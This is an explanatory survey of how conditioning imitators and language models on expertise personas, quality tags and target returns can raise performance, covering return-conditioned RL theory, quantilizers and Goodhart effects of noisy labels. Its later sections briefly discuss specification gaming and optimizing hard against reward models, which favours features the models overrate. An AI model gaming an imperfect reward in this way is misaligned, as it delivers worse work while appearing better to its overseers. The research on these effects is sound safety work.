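# Eliciting above-average performance by conditioning on expertise and quality signals

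## What it means to ask an imitator for better work

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a model a skill from recorded examples, called demonstrations. A demonstration can be a paragraph of text, a game of chess, or the motor commands that carried a robot arm through a task. An imitator is a model trained to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. Large language models start out as imitators because they are pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human writing.

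Large collections of demonstrations nearly always mix good work with bad. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes two ways to handle this. One is to train only on attempts whose score clears a threshold. The other is to train on every attempt, labeled with its score, and later ask the model for a high score. In the second approach, the score serves as a quality signal, meaning any input associated with good or bad work.

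It is less obvious how good the resulting work can be. The imitator might do slightly better than the average contributor, match the best one, or do something that nobody in the data ever did. Some people expect AI systems trained on human text to stay near human ability, in both harmful and useful skills. That expectation is much less justified than it seems if asking for better work can make an imitator perform well beyond its best demonstrations.

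### Whose work an imitator reproduces

Training rewards an imitator for matching its data, bad parts included, so a sample drawn without further instruction resembles the work of a contributor picked at random. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this with a toy encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author: some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, contradictions included. Each article had a single author, and nothing in the text named the author's type. After training on 10,000 articles, a small neural network produced articles that fitted the three types in shares of 31%, 33% and 36%, imitating one type at a time rather than blending all three.

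A simple classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state midway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type of author, 89% of the statements it generated were of that type.

These imaginary authors differed in consistency but not otherwise in quality. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, study truthfulness, which is closer to quality. They treat web text as the output of truthful and untruthful sources, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and InfoWars, and propose that a language model infers from context which kind it is continuing. A classifier could predict somewhat better than chance whether the model's answer would be true, using only its internal state as it processed the question. Further training on true answers raised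 the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false ones cut it to 10%. On a separate set of misconceptions, the gain was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, so the switch to a truthful author looks less clear-cut than the larger gain suggests.

A model's default output is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports what models wrote when given topic-neutral openings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, the lowest share of any model family compared, but they do not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks.

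Chatbot developers have already done some of the asking before a user types anything. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a prompt that sets up a helpful assistant conditions the model "in the sense of probability distributions", and post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) then refines that one character. A user who types "you are an expert" is therefore not starting from a random contributor, and whatever the phrase adds comes on top of what the developer has done.

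### Personas, tags and target scores

An expert persona is a prompt telling a language model that it is an expert, usually in a named field. Describing a character can have a similar effect. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a prompt in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt introduced Pat as a physicist, the model continued with the correct prediction that both fall at the same rate. When it introduced Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat bet that the ball would fall faster, then correctly explained why Pat was wrong. The model produced the correct physics both times, so the description of Pat determined whether Pat predicted correctly.

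A quality tag is a token or short label placed before a text in the training data to indicate its quality. The name of a source can also indicate quality, though less directly. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. Their model correctly answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts.

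In games and control tasks, where software scores every attempt, the quality signal can be a number. The return is the total reward from one attempt, and the return-to-go is the part collected from the current step to the end. Return-conditioned learning labels each action in past attempts with its return-to-go, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation and that number. At run time the user supplies a high target return, and after each step the program subtracts the reward just received. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) apply a language-model architecture to this task in *Decision Transformer* and compare the target return to a prompt that sets the level of expertise.

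### Conditioning as reweighting

The likeness is exact. Write x for the situation (a question, a board position, the state of a robot), y for the output and q for the quality signal. A plain imitator estimates p(y | x), the distribution of outputs that follow x in the data. A conditioned one estimates p(y | x, q), and Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y | x, q) = p(y | x) × p(q | x, y) / p(q | x)

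The fraction is a weight that is above 1 for outputs that occur with the signal more often than outputs in general do, and below 1 for those that occur with it less often. Conditioning therefore shifts the ordinary distribution towards outputs associated with q. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives the same expression for policies, or rules for choosing actions, with the return in place of q.

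The formula implies some limits. If the signal is independent of the output, the weight is 1 everywhere and nothing changes. An output with zero probability under plain imitation keeps zero probability, whatever the signal. The weight also measures only association. The word "expert" makes a language model more likely to produce the kind of text that appears near that word, which may include jargon and a confident tone. Accuracy improves only to the extent that such text is more accurate.

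Suppose that 90% of the authors in a data set answer questions correctly 60% of the time, that the other 10% are experts who are right 90% of the time, and that every author writes the same amount. A plain imitator is then right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 63% of the time. Conditioning on expertise, with perfect information about who the experts are, raises that to 90%.

Now suppose the label "expert" is imperfect: it is attached to 80% of the experts, but also to 20% of everybody else. Because the others outnumber the experts nine to one, labelled experts make up 8% of all authors and labelled non-experts make up 18%. Only 8 in 26, or 31%, of the labelled authors are experts, so conditioning on the label gives 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.6, or about 69% correct answers. The formula gives the same result: 28.6% of correct answers carry the label, against 26% of all answers, so correct answers get a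 weight of 1.10, and 63% × 1.10 is again about 69%. The noisy label gains about 6 of the 27 points that perfect information would have gained.

The 90% ceiling applies only to signals about the author. If a grader instead ticked each correct answer, an ideal imitator conditioned on the tick would correctly answer every question that has a ticked answer in the data, although no single author did so. A return is closer to the tick than to the label because it is a score for the attempt, regardless of who made it.

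All of this assumes that the requested signal occurs in the data. Coverage is how often the situation or return that the user asks for appears among the demonstrations. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, write the conditional probability as a count. They take every stretch of past experience that began in the current state, lasted the requested number of steps and earned the requested reward, and find the share that opened with a given action. In their toy world, which allows only three distinct trajectories, an agent in the starting state should take one action to earn 2 in one step and a different action to earn 1. No trajectory matches a request for 3, so the count gives zero divided by zero. A neural network used in place of the count will still output an action, but Bayes' rule no longer determines which one. The choice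 depends on how the network generalises from the returns it was trained on.

### Four outcomes

"Better than the data" can describe several quite different results, and much of the disagreement about conditioning goes away once they have separate names.

The weakest sense of "better" is above average, meaning that the conditioned imitator beats the same imitator without the signal, for example by 69% to 63%. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that even this is not guaranteed, because imitation conditioned on outcomes does not necessarily improve a policy. Luck is one reason it can fail, since high scores in a game of chance go with whatever the lucky players happened to do.

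Performing near the best demonstration means reaching the top of what the data contain, which is 90% in the example. The natural baseline is top-percent cloning, which imitates only the best-scoring share of the data. A conditioned model that only matches this baseline has worked as a filter, though a convenient one, because the user can choose the cut-off after training.

An imitator may also outperform every demonstrator. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, define this as earning a higher average reward on the test questions than any individual source. One way to do this is stitching. If one demonstration starts well and ends badly, and another does the reverse, a model that joins the good halves beats both. The other way is removing errors. Abreu and colleagues trained a language model on the writings of 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20%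 of the facts right and made independent mistakes on the rest. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer, but stayed near the level of a single expert when it sampled answers in proportion to their learned probabilities. *Transcendence* (2024) reports a matching result for a toy classification task, in which a model outperforms its noisy teachers when they are diverse and the sampling favours the most probable answer.

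The gain in both experiments came from a vote among the demonstrators and needed no quality signal. If an experiment adds an expert prompt and also makes sampling less random, the prompt may be credited with an improvement that came from the vote. Voting can also fail, because people often share mistakes. If all the non-experts in the worked example give the same wrong answer, they outvote the experts even after conditioning on the noisy label, since they make up 69% of the labelled group. Abreu and colleagues point to a remedy that needs no explicit request for expertise. Lawyers comment on law more often than other people do, so a legal question already tilts the imitator towards lawyers.

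Strictly, extrapolation is performance better than the best demonstration, obtained because the user requested a higher quality value than any in the data. A model that outperforms its demonstrators by averaging out their errors, when asked for an ordinary score, has not extrapolated, because the request did not cause the improvement. Srivastava and colleagues suggest intuitively why extrapolation might be possible. After hitting a ball a few times and noting its speed, an agent should be able to work out that making the ball go faster takes a harder hit. Their best-known measurement, however, shows control within the range the data covers. In a simulated lunar-landing game, the returns a trained agent obtained had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns requested, and, notably, the agent could still produce the low scores of its early training on demand.

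### Origins in 2019

The modern versions of these methods appeared within a few months of one another. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with "control codes", most of which named the text's source. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the horror code and a satisfied customer's review under the reviews code. The codes controlled style, source and task, but not ability. Users could also specify a review's star rating, but the stars rated the product, so five stars called for a positive review, not necessarily a well-written one.

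In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, the request can be a number. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed that an agent should treat rewards as commands, such as "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them. Every stretch of a past attempt shows how to get the reward it earned in the time it took, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples. Schmidhuber also proposed asking for more than the data contain, and one of his suggested settings for the desired reward is twice the highest total ever achieved. In the companion paper, Srivastava and colleagues asked for less. They requested total rewards between the average of the best attempts so far and one standard deviation above it, let the agent try, added the new attempts to the data and trained again. If an agent trained this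 way ends up far better than its first demonstrations, it has done so by collecting better ones along the way.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method at the same time. They reasoned that a mediocre attempt is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre score, so a model could learn from attempts of every quality and perhaps generalise to higher scores than any it had seen. They acknowledged that this might only sometimes happen. They also tested the method using only a fixed dataset of a million steps per task from a half-trained policy. Conditioning on the return did about as well as plain imitation. Conditioning on the advantage (how much better an action should turn out than the policy's average action in the same situation) beat the average of the data, which is the weakest of the four outcomes.

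## What theory says about conditioning on high returns

Schmidhuber suggested asking an imitator for twice the best score on record before anyone had worked out how even a perfectly trained one would respond. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed this in 2022 for offline learning, where the imitator has a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot gather more. They began with the most favourable case, in which data is unlimited and the model fits it exactly, and showed that even then, asking for a high return can make an imitator perform worse than the people it learned from.

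### From the behaviour policy to the conditioned policy

The behaviour policy is the rule that produced the data. Write β(a | s) for the probability that it takes action a in state s, and g for the return. With the return as the quality signal, Bayes' rule gives the policy that return-conditioned training aims at, in which the fraction is the weight on each action:

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

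The return depends on everything that happens after an action, so the action gets credit for the demonstrator's later moves and the environment's response as well as for its own merits.

The formula also limits how much conditioning can raise an action's probability. P(g | s, a) is at most 1, so the weight is at most 1 / P(g | s). If a tenth of the attempts from some state earned the requested return, conditioning can make an action at most ten times as likely. A brilliant move that demonstrators made once in 1,000 attempts would then appear at most once in 100. Amplifying it further requires requesting a rarer return, and most of the problems with conditioning arise when the requested return is rare.

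### A guarantee with three conditions

The main theorem covers attempts of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The user sets a target f(s) for each state, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues make three assumptions about it:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy earns exactly the target return with probability at least α.
- Near-determinism: each action in each state has one normal result, and the probability of any other reward or next state is at most ε.
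- Consistency: the target drops by exactly the reward collected, so f(s) = f(s′) + r, where s′ is the next state and r the reward.

Under these assumptions, the conditioned policy's average return J obeys the bound

average initial target − J ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. An ideal imitator then achieves any return that the behaviour policy sometimes earns, and it acts optimally if the target is the best achievable return. But α must be above zero, so that best return must already occur in the data. The theorem therefore gives no support for extrapolating to returns higher than the best demonstration's.

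When outcomes are partly random, conditioning on a rarer target can lead to a larger shortfall, because luck accounts for more of the attempts that reach it. For example, if a task has ten steps, one action in a thousand has an unexpected result, and one attempt in ten reaches the target, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one attempt in a thousand reaches the target, the bound rises to about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum is 10.

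The 2019 methods also let the agent make new attempts and retrain on them. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loop reaches optimal behaviour in deterministic environments and, under some further conditions, nearly optimal behaviour in environments close enough to deterministic. In other environments, the loop can be unstable. In one of the paper's random environments, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the agent's success rate jump.

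### Asking for luck

The damage appears even in a choice between two actions that the demonstrators take equally often. With ε = 0.1, one action always returns 0.9. The other returns 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 0.1.

When the imitator is asked for a return of 1, the highest on record, the safe action gets a weight of zero because it never paid exactly 1. The gamble paid 1 in 10% of cases, compared with 5% for all attempts together, so its weight is 2 and its probability rises from 50% to 100%. The imitator therefore always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, less than the 0.5 the demonstrators earned by choosing at random. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply.

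Asking for 0.9 would fix this example if the user knew that 0.9 was the right number. In other cases, no requested return gets the best performance. Suppose a good action wins one point 90% of the time and a bad action wins one point 10% of the time, but demonstrators choose the good action only 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of all wins, so an imitator asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. That is well above the demonstrators' average of 0.18, but always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, gives a lower average than asking for 1.

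Conditioning on high returns can fail because successful attempts are a biased sample of how the world behaves. The gambles that scored 1, for example, are only the ones that paid off. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a precise condition for success: with unlimited data, a conditioned imitator reliably achieves a goal if and only if knowing that an attempt reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to its actions. Returns usually don't meet this condition in games of chance. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, a decision transformer won at most 57% of games, and going from 5% of the training data to the full 5 million steps made no difference.

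To fix this, they replace each attempt's own return with an average over attempts that involved similar decisions. One network sorts attempts into groups, and another predicts the environment's next state. Training penalises the sorting network whenever its groups make that prediction easier, which pushes it to group attempts by the agent's actions rather than by chance events. Each attempt is then labelled with its group's average return. In the two-action example, groups that separated the actions would have labels of 0.9 and 0.1, and asking for the higher label would select the safe action. In 2048, this method won 81% of games.

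Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that the grouping method ignores randomness in the rewards themselves and can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return. They instead learn a compact code for the future of each attempt, constrained to contain no information about random rewards or transitions. A second model estimates the average return for each code, and at run time the program samples many codes and uses the one with the highest estimate. Both methods rely on estimating average returns, which is much of the work that return-conditioned learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

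Conditioning on success is safe, however, if the success label reflects the average return. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its return. Conditioning exactly on that label never lowers average performance. In the two-action example, the safe action is labeled a success 90% of the time and the gamble 10%, so the imitator chooses the safe action 90% of the time and averages 0.82.

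The gain can be very small, though. Russo shows that, for a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always taking the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

A stricter definition of success can do better, up to a point. Russo simulated a choice among 99 erratic options averaging 0.5 and one steady option averaging 0.9. Counting only returns above a fairly high threshold as successes favored the steady option much more strongly than the safe label did. At still higher thresholds, the successes came from the erratic options' occasional extreme returns, and performance fell below that of the original random choice.

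This kind of luck matters less for a language model writing on its own, because adding a word to a text has only one possible result. It matters again if the grading is noisy, or in a conversation, where the model does not control the other person's replies.

### Too few good attempts

Conditioning on high returns requires coverage even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a game of H steps in which the first move leads to one of two branches. One wrong move ends the scoring. On the better branch, each correct move earns 1 point, but the demonstrators make it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, each correct move earns half a point, and they make it 50% of the time.

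Collecting k points on the better branch takes k correct moves in a row, which has probability 0.1^k. On the worse branch it takes 2k correct moves, which has probability 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k. Attempts that scored 3 points therefore came mostly from the worse branch, so an imitator asked for 3 points will usually choose that branch. In a game of H steps, the worse branch yields at most H/2 points, so only a request for more than H/2 is useful. Demonstrators score that highly less than once in 10^(H/2) attempts, so a 20-step game would need more than ten billion recorded attempts to expect one such score.

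Dynamic programming, the standard alternative, avoids this problem. It works backwards, valuing each state by the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the next state's value. It needs examples of each step but no complete high-scoring attempt, and one in ten attempts on the better branch begins with a correct move. Its guarantees rest on less intuitive assumptions about the model, and it is often unstable in practice.

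A shortage of good attempts limits top-percent cloning much as it limits conditioning, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove similar bounds for both. Conditioning may do better when the network can learn something useful about the task from poor attempts, which cloning discards. However, conditioning also requires the network to learn how to behave at every level of return.

The shortage also appeared in a simulation in which a point moves around a plane. The data were 100 random walks of 400 steps each. Each step in the goal region earned 1 point, but each step in a larger ring around it lost 1 point, so walks that reached the goal usually lost more than they gained. Return-conditioned models trained on these walks never scored above zero. They did well when the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal.

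### Joining the halves of different attempts

Stitching, which means combining good parts of different attempts, would reduce the need for complete good attempts, but conditioning on returns does not generally achieve it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example with two groups of demonstrators. The first group begins at one point, picks its first move at random, and always makes the wrong second move if it reaches a certain junction. The second group begins elsewhere, reaches the same junction, makes the right move and earns a return of 1.

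Together, the two groups cover the whole route from the start to the reward. But every attempt from the start earned 0, so we can only ask the imitator for 0 there. It then picks its first move at random. At the junction we are still asking for 0, so it copies the wrong second move and never earns anything.

To test whether neural networks would do better than this calculation, the researchers built an easy and a hard version of the problem in the point simulation. In the easy version, some attempts went upwards from the start without reaching the goal, and others came from the left and reached it. A simple network that was given only the current position and the requested return did almost as well as dynamic programming. A decision transformer, which uses the history of the attempt, failed completely because it continued upwards, as every recorded attempt with that history had done.

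The hard version added attempts that headed right from the starting point, away from the useful crossing point. The simple network now failed too, doing no better than top-percent cloning. It had succeeded earlier by copying the usual behaviour at the starting point, not because of the high target. That behaviour happened to lead to a place where the data included a path to the goal.

### Returns that nobody earned

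In the two-step example, no attempt from the start earned a return of 1, so conditioning on 1 there makes the weight 0/0, which is undefined, as in the toy world of Srivastava and colleagues. The weight is also undefined for any return above the highest the behaviour policy can earn. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this gap in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* and apply the formula only where it is defined.

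The training loss sums −log π(a | s, g) over the recorded combinations of state s, action a and return g, where π is the model's policy. It has no term for returns that never occurred in the data, so two networks can fit the data equally well and still respond in opposite ways when asked for such a return.

A network asked for a higher return than any in its training data might continue a trend from the lower returns, which would be useful if harder hits had always produced faster balls. It might instead treat the request like the nearest familiar one, or ignore it and act like a typical demonstrator, as the simple network seems to have done in the easy stitching test. We can only find out which of these a given model will do by running experiments.

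Trained models can miss even ordinary targets. Wachi and colleagues tested decision transformers that take a target for safety costs as well as one for reward. Some exceeded their cost target, while others were needlessly cautious. To fix this, they adjust the target, searching for a good value through careful trials in the real environment.

### The best return on record at each state

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, recover stitching by dropping the consistency condition. At each step, their method, R2CSL, conditions on the highest return that the data contain from the current state onwards, rather than fixing a target at the start and subtracting rewards from it as they are received.

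In the two-step example, the target return is still 0 at the start, so the first move is random. If the imitator reaches the junction, the target rises to 1, the return the second group earned from there, and the imitator makes the right move. It now succeeds half the time instead of never. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the deterministic case, this policy is at least as good as any that conventional targets can produce.

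Relabelling the data also fixes the first move. The program works backwards through each attempt and replaces the return-to-go at each step with the immediate reward plus the best recorded return from the next state, whenever that sum is higher. The first group's failed attempts through the junction are now labelled 1 at the start, so asking for 1 there selects the move to the junction. In deterministic environments, H − 1 passes of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions the demonstrators took in each state. This policy can outperform every demonstrator, but only by recombining their actions. The relabelling procedure is very close to dynamic programming.

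When the state space is large or continuous, the best return on record has to be estimated. One version of R2CSL uses quantile regression, which estimates, for example, the level that 99% of returns from a state fall below. The right percentage depends on coverage. In a simulated maze, 95% was high enough when 10% of the attempts showed the way to the goal, but 99% was needed when only 1% did.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method, R2CSL, with a plain return-conditioned network on nine datasets of simulated walking and running. They set the plain network's target as a fraction of the distance from a random policy's score to an expert's. With data from a half-trained running robot, raising the target from 0.7 to 1.1 cut the score from 43 to 25. With data that included expert attempts by a walking robot, the same change raised the score from 65 to 106. Whether an extreme target helped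 depended on whether the data could support it. R2CSL did not require choosing a target, and with quantile regression it scored 602 in total, against 524 for the best fixed target.

Pushing R2CSL's own estimate to an extreme had less consistent effects. In a version that used a method other than quantile regression, raising the setting from 0.9 to 0.999 lowered the score on one hopping dataset from 57 to 46. But across all nine datasets, raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changed that version's total score and increased the quantile version's from 602 to 623. Aiming for the highest returns in the data seems less risky than choosing a target without regard to the data.

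R2CSL does not solve the luck problem. In the two-action example, the highest recorded return is 1, so the method would choose the gamble every time. Liu and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem.

### What the proofs leave open about large networks

A larger network would not fix the luck problem, because it occurs even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. A larger network might reduce the need for coverage, however. The proofs require coverage because they do not assume that a model can generalize from requests it has seen to ones it hasn't, and the main appeal of large networks is that they do this well.

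Brandfonbrener and colleagues have a result for limited data, but it assumes a finite set of candidate policies and requires the target return to occur in the data. The part of the error due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so halving that part takes 16 times as many attempts. Russo's guarantee that performance never falls is for exact conditioning and mostly doesn't cover limited data or the errors of trained models. Štrupl and colleagues don't cover either.

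The gap is especially wide for language because a language model's state is the whole text so far, and a long text almost never occurs twice. The formula, computed from literal counts, is 0/0 for most long prompts, even ordinary ones, yet language models often continue them sensibly. An undefined formula therefore shows only that the data alone do not determine the answer, not that the answer will be bad.

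Brandfonbrener and colleagues accept that a network might extrapolate usefully to a return it had not seen in training, but they report that this did not happen in their controlled tests. However, the networks they tested were small. The simple one had two layers of 256 units, the decision transformer had three layers, and both learned each task from scratch.

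## How much selecting on a noisy quality label can gain

The gain an ideal imitator gets from selecting among the kinds of work already in its data can be calculated, but only experiments can show whether a network extrapolates beyond them. When conditioned on a label for high quality, an ideal imitator in effect draws at random from the works with that label. Its gain depends on how high the requested label is and how closely the labels track true quality.

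### Stricter requests and smaller gains

If quality is normally distributed and the label is exact, the top share p of works averages φ(z)/p standard deviations above the mean. Here z is the cut-off that a share p of works exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

| Share selected | Average quality (standard deviations above the mean) | Divergence, log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
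| 10% | 1.75 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 6.91 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 9.21 |

Tightening the request from the top 10% to the top 1% gains 0.91 standard deviations. Tightening it to the top 0.1% gains another 0.70, and to the top 0.01% another 0.59.

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far behaviour has moved from ordinary behaviour. It averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Each selected output becomes 1/p times as likely, so the average is log(1/p). Developers who train language models on human ratings often penalise this divergence to keep the model close to its original behaviour. When quality is normally distributed, no distribution with divergence K can average more than √(2K) standard deviations above the mean, so doubling this limit takes four times the divergence.

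Other methods can gain far less from the same divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for a string of text that a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, would score very highly. A chatbot that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a divergence of 13.35 but would score only about 0.026 points higher on average. With that much divergence, conditioning could select the best one in roughly 630,000 outputs.

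### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limited selection as a safety measure. Her quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top share q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. An imitator conditioned exactly on a top-q label is a quantilizer whose base distribution is its ordinary behaviour.

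Selecting the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so the average harm from side effects that the ranking misses can rise by at most the same factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this factor as 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. If the label is exact and quality is normally distributed, selecting the top 1% instead of the top 10% increases the gain by about half and raises the limit on hidden harm tenfold. The harm reaches this limit only if all of it comes from the selected actions.

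The factor of 1/q compounds when selection is repeated. Choosing from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. Conditioning a language model on one label for a whole text avoids this, because the factor applies only once.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested top-percent cloning with a flawed label, using quantilizers that imitate the top share of human demonstrations. In a simulated hopping task, the label was how far the robot leaned forward, while true performance was how long it kept going plus how far it travelled. Imitating the top 1% of 3,835 attempts clearly beat imitating all of them. In a driving task and a pinball game, selection did somewhat worse than imitating every attempt. In all three tasks, selection beat an agent trained to maximise the label, which earned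 high labels but performed badly.

The theory did not predict this pattern. Taylor's guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its label suggests. Without that limit, large unrecorded benefits among other actions could hide unlimited harm among the top-labelled ones, and Carey proves that in that case only plain imitation has any guarantee. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks that met the requirement, yet selection helped most in hopping.

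### Shrinkage

Now suppose that the label m is the true quality v plus an independent error e, both normal with mean zero. Write a for the variance of quality and b for the variance of the error. For a given label, the probability of each quality level is proportional to

exp(−v² / 2a) × exp(−(m − v)² / 2b)

The first factor reflects how common that quality is, and the second how common the error is that would turn it into the label m. Collecting the terms in v gives another bell curve, centred on

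E[v | m] = m × a / (a + b)

If the error varies as much as quality does, the fraction is one half, so a label of 3 implies an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5.

When selecting a top share by label, the gain is multiplied by the square root of that fraction, rather than by the fraction itself, because noise also spreads out the labels and raises the average label in the top share. This square root is the correlation between label and quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write it as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is b/a, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. With equal variances it is 0.71, so the top 1% by label averages about 1.88 instead of 2.67. Reaching 2.67 would require selecting the best one in about 4,600 by label. Improving the labels is usually easier. Averaging four independent grades per work, for example, raises the top 1% to 2.38.

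A label that ranks the whole dataset well may still rank the best work poorly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between label and quality within the selected group falls towards zero as selection tightens, although very slowly for normally distributed errors. In the equal-variance example, it drops from 0.71 overall to 0.30 within the top 1%. The group's average quality still keeps rising, because the shrinkage formula has no upper limit.

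### Heavy and light tails

This unlimited rise depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with financial returns. When quality and error are both normal, a very high label usually comes from a fairly high value of each, because an extreme value of either alone is much rarer. When errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely cause of a very high label is a very large error on work of ordinary quality.

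Kwa and colleagues give conditions under which the gain disappears entirely. Quality must have a finite mean and be independent of the error, and two things must be true of the tails:

- The error is subexponential. At high thresholds, the sum of two independent errors exceeds the threshold about twice as often as one error does, because a single large error is nearly always responsible.
- Quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error: for some p above 1, t^p × P(v > t) / P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows.

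The average quality of works labelled t or higher then returns to the average of all works as t increases. Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which average quality instead rises without limit. Here too the error must be independent of quality, and quality must have a finite mean and no upper bound. The ratio P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) must also go to zero as t increases. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio is constant.

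El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the label's errors are exponential and average 0.2, expected quality levels off at 0.81 however high the requested label. If the errors instead follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, expected quality rises and then falls as the requested label increases. As a rough guide, they suggest that selecting less than the top 14% may be counterproductive even when label and quality have a correlation of 0.99, and that selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

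A bug in the grading can have a similar effect. If one work in 1,000 in the equal-variance example gets a label of 10 regardless of its quality, selecting the top 1% still works fairly well, with an average quality of about 1.72. But the top 0.1% consists almost entirely of works affected by the bug, whose average quality is zero.

If errors in the label are independent of quality, requesting even an extremely high label gives average quality at least as high as making no request. For any given size of error, a high label requires quality to be above some level, and excluding anything below that level cannot lower the average.

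Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which kind of tail real labels have. The scores that one of them gave to 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normal. This is encouraging for moderate selection, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about errors that occur once in a million. The distribution of scores also cannot show whether the errors were independent of quality.

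### Errors that depend on quality

Real labels probably violate the independence assumption more often than any other. Complicated work is harder to grade, so its labels are likely to have larger errors. Lucky gambles and unfounded claims of expertise also produce labels that are too high.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the theory to errors that vary with quality. If both are normal and have covariance c, the expected quality at very high labels is approximately

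m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When c = 0, this is the shrinkage formula. The assumption that quality varies more than the error keeps the fraction positive. The fraction can turn negative if the error varies more than quality and mostly favours bad work. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a label of 2 implies a quality half a standard deviation below average. Asking for work with higher labels would then produce worse work, even though every distribution involved is light-tailed.

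A label can also mislead even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Works within one standard deviation of the mean get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other works get exact labels. Very high labels then come far more often from mediocre works with large errors than from exceptional works. As the requested label rises, the selection therefore increasingly consists of works no more than one standard deviation above average.

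Heavy-tailed errors do more damage when the lowest-quality works get the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse such a case, in which quality cannot fall below zero. Expected quality falls to zero as the requested label rises. In one version, doubling the label cuts expected quality to a quarter. Surprisingly, a lighter error tail makes quality fall faster in this family of examples.

In earlier experiments, training a language model hard against a small reward model eventually made its answers worse. This should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. Hard training may favour features that the reward model overrates and people dislike.

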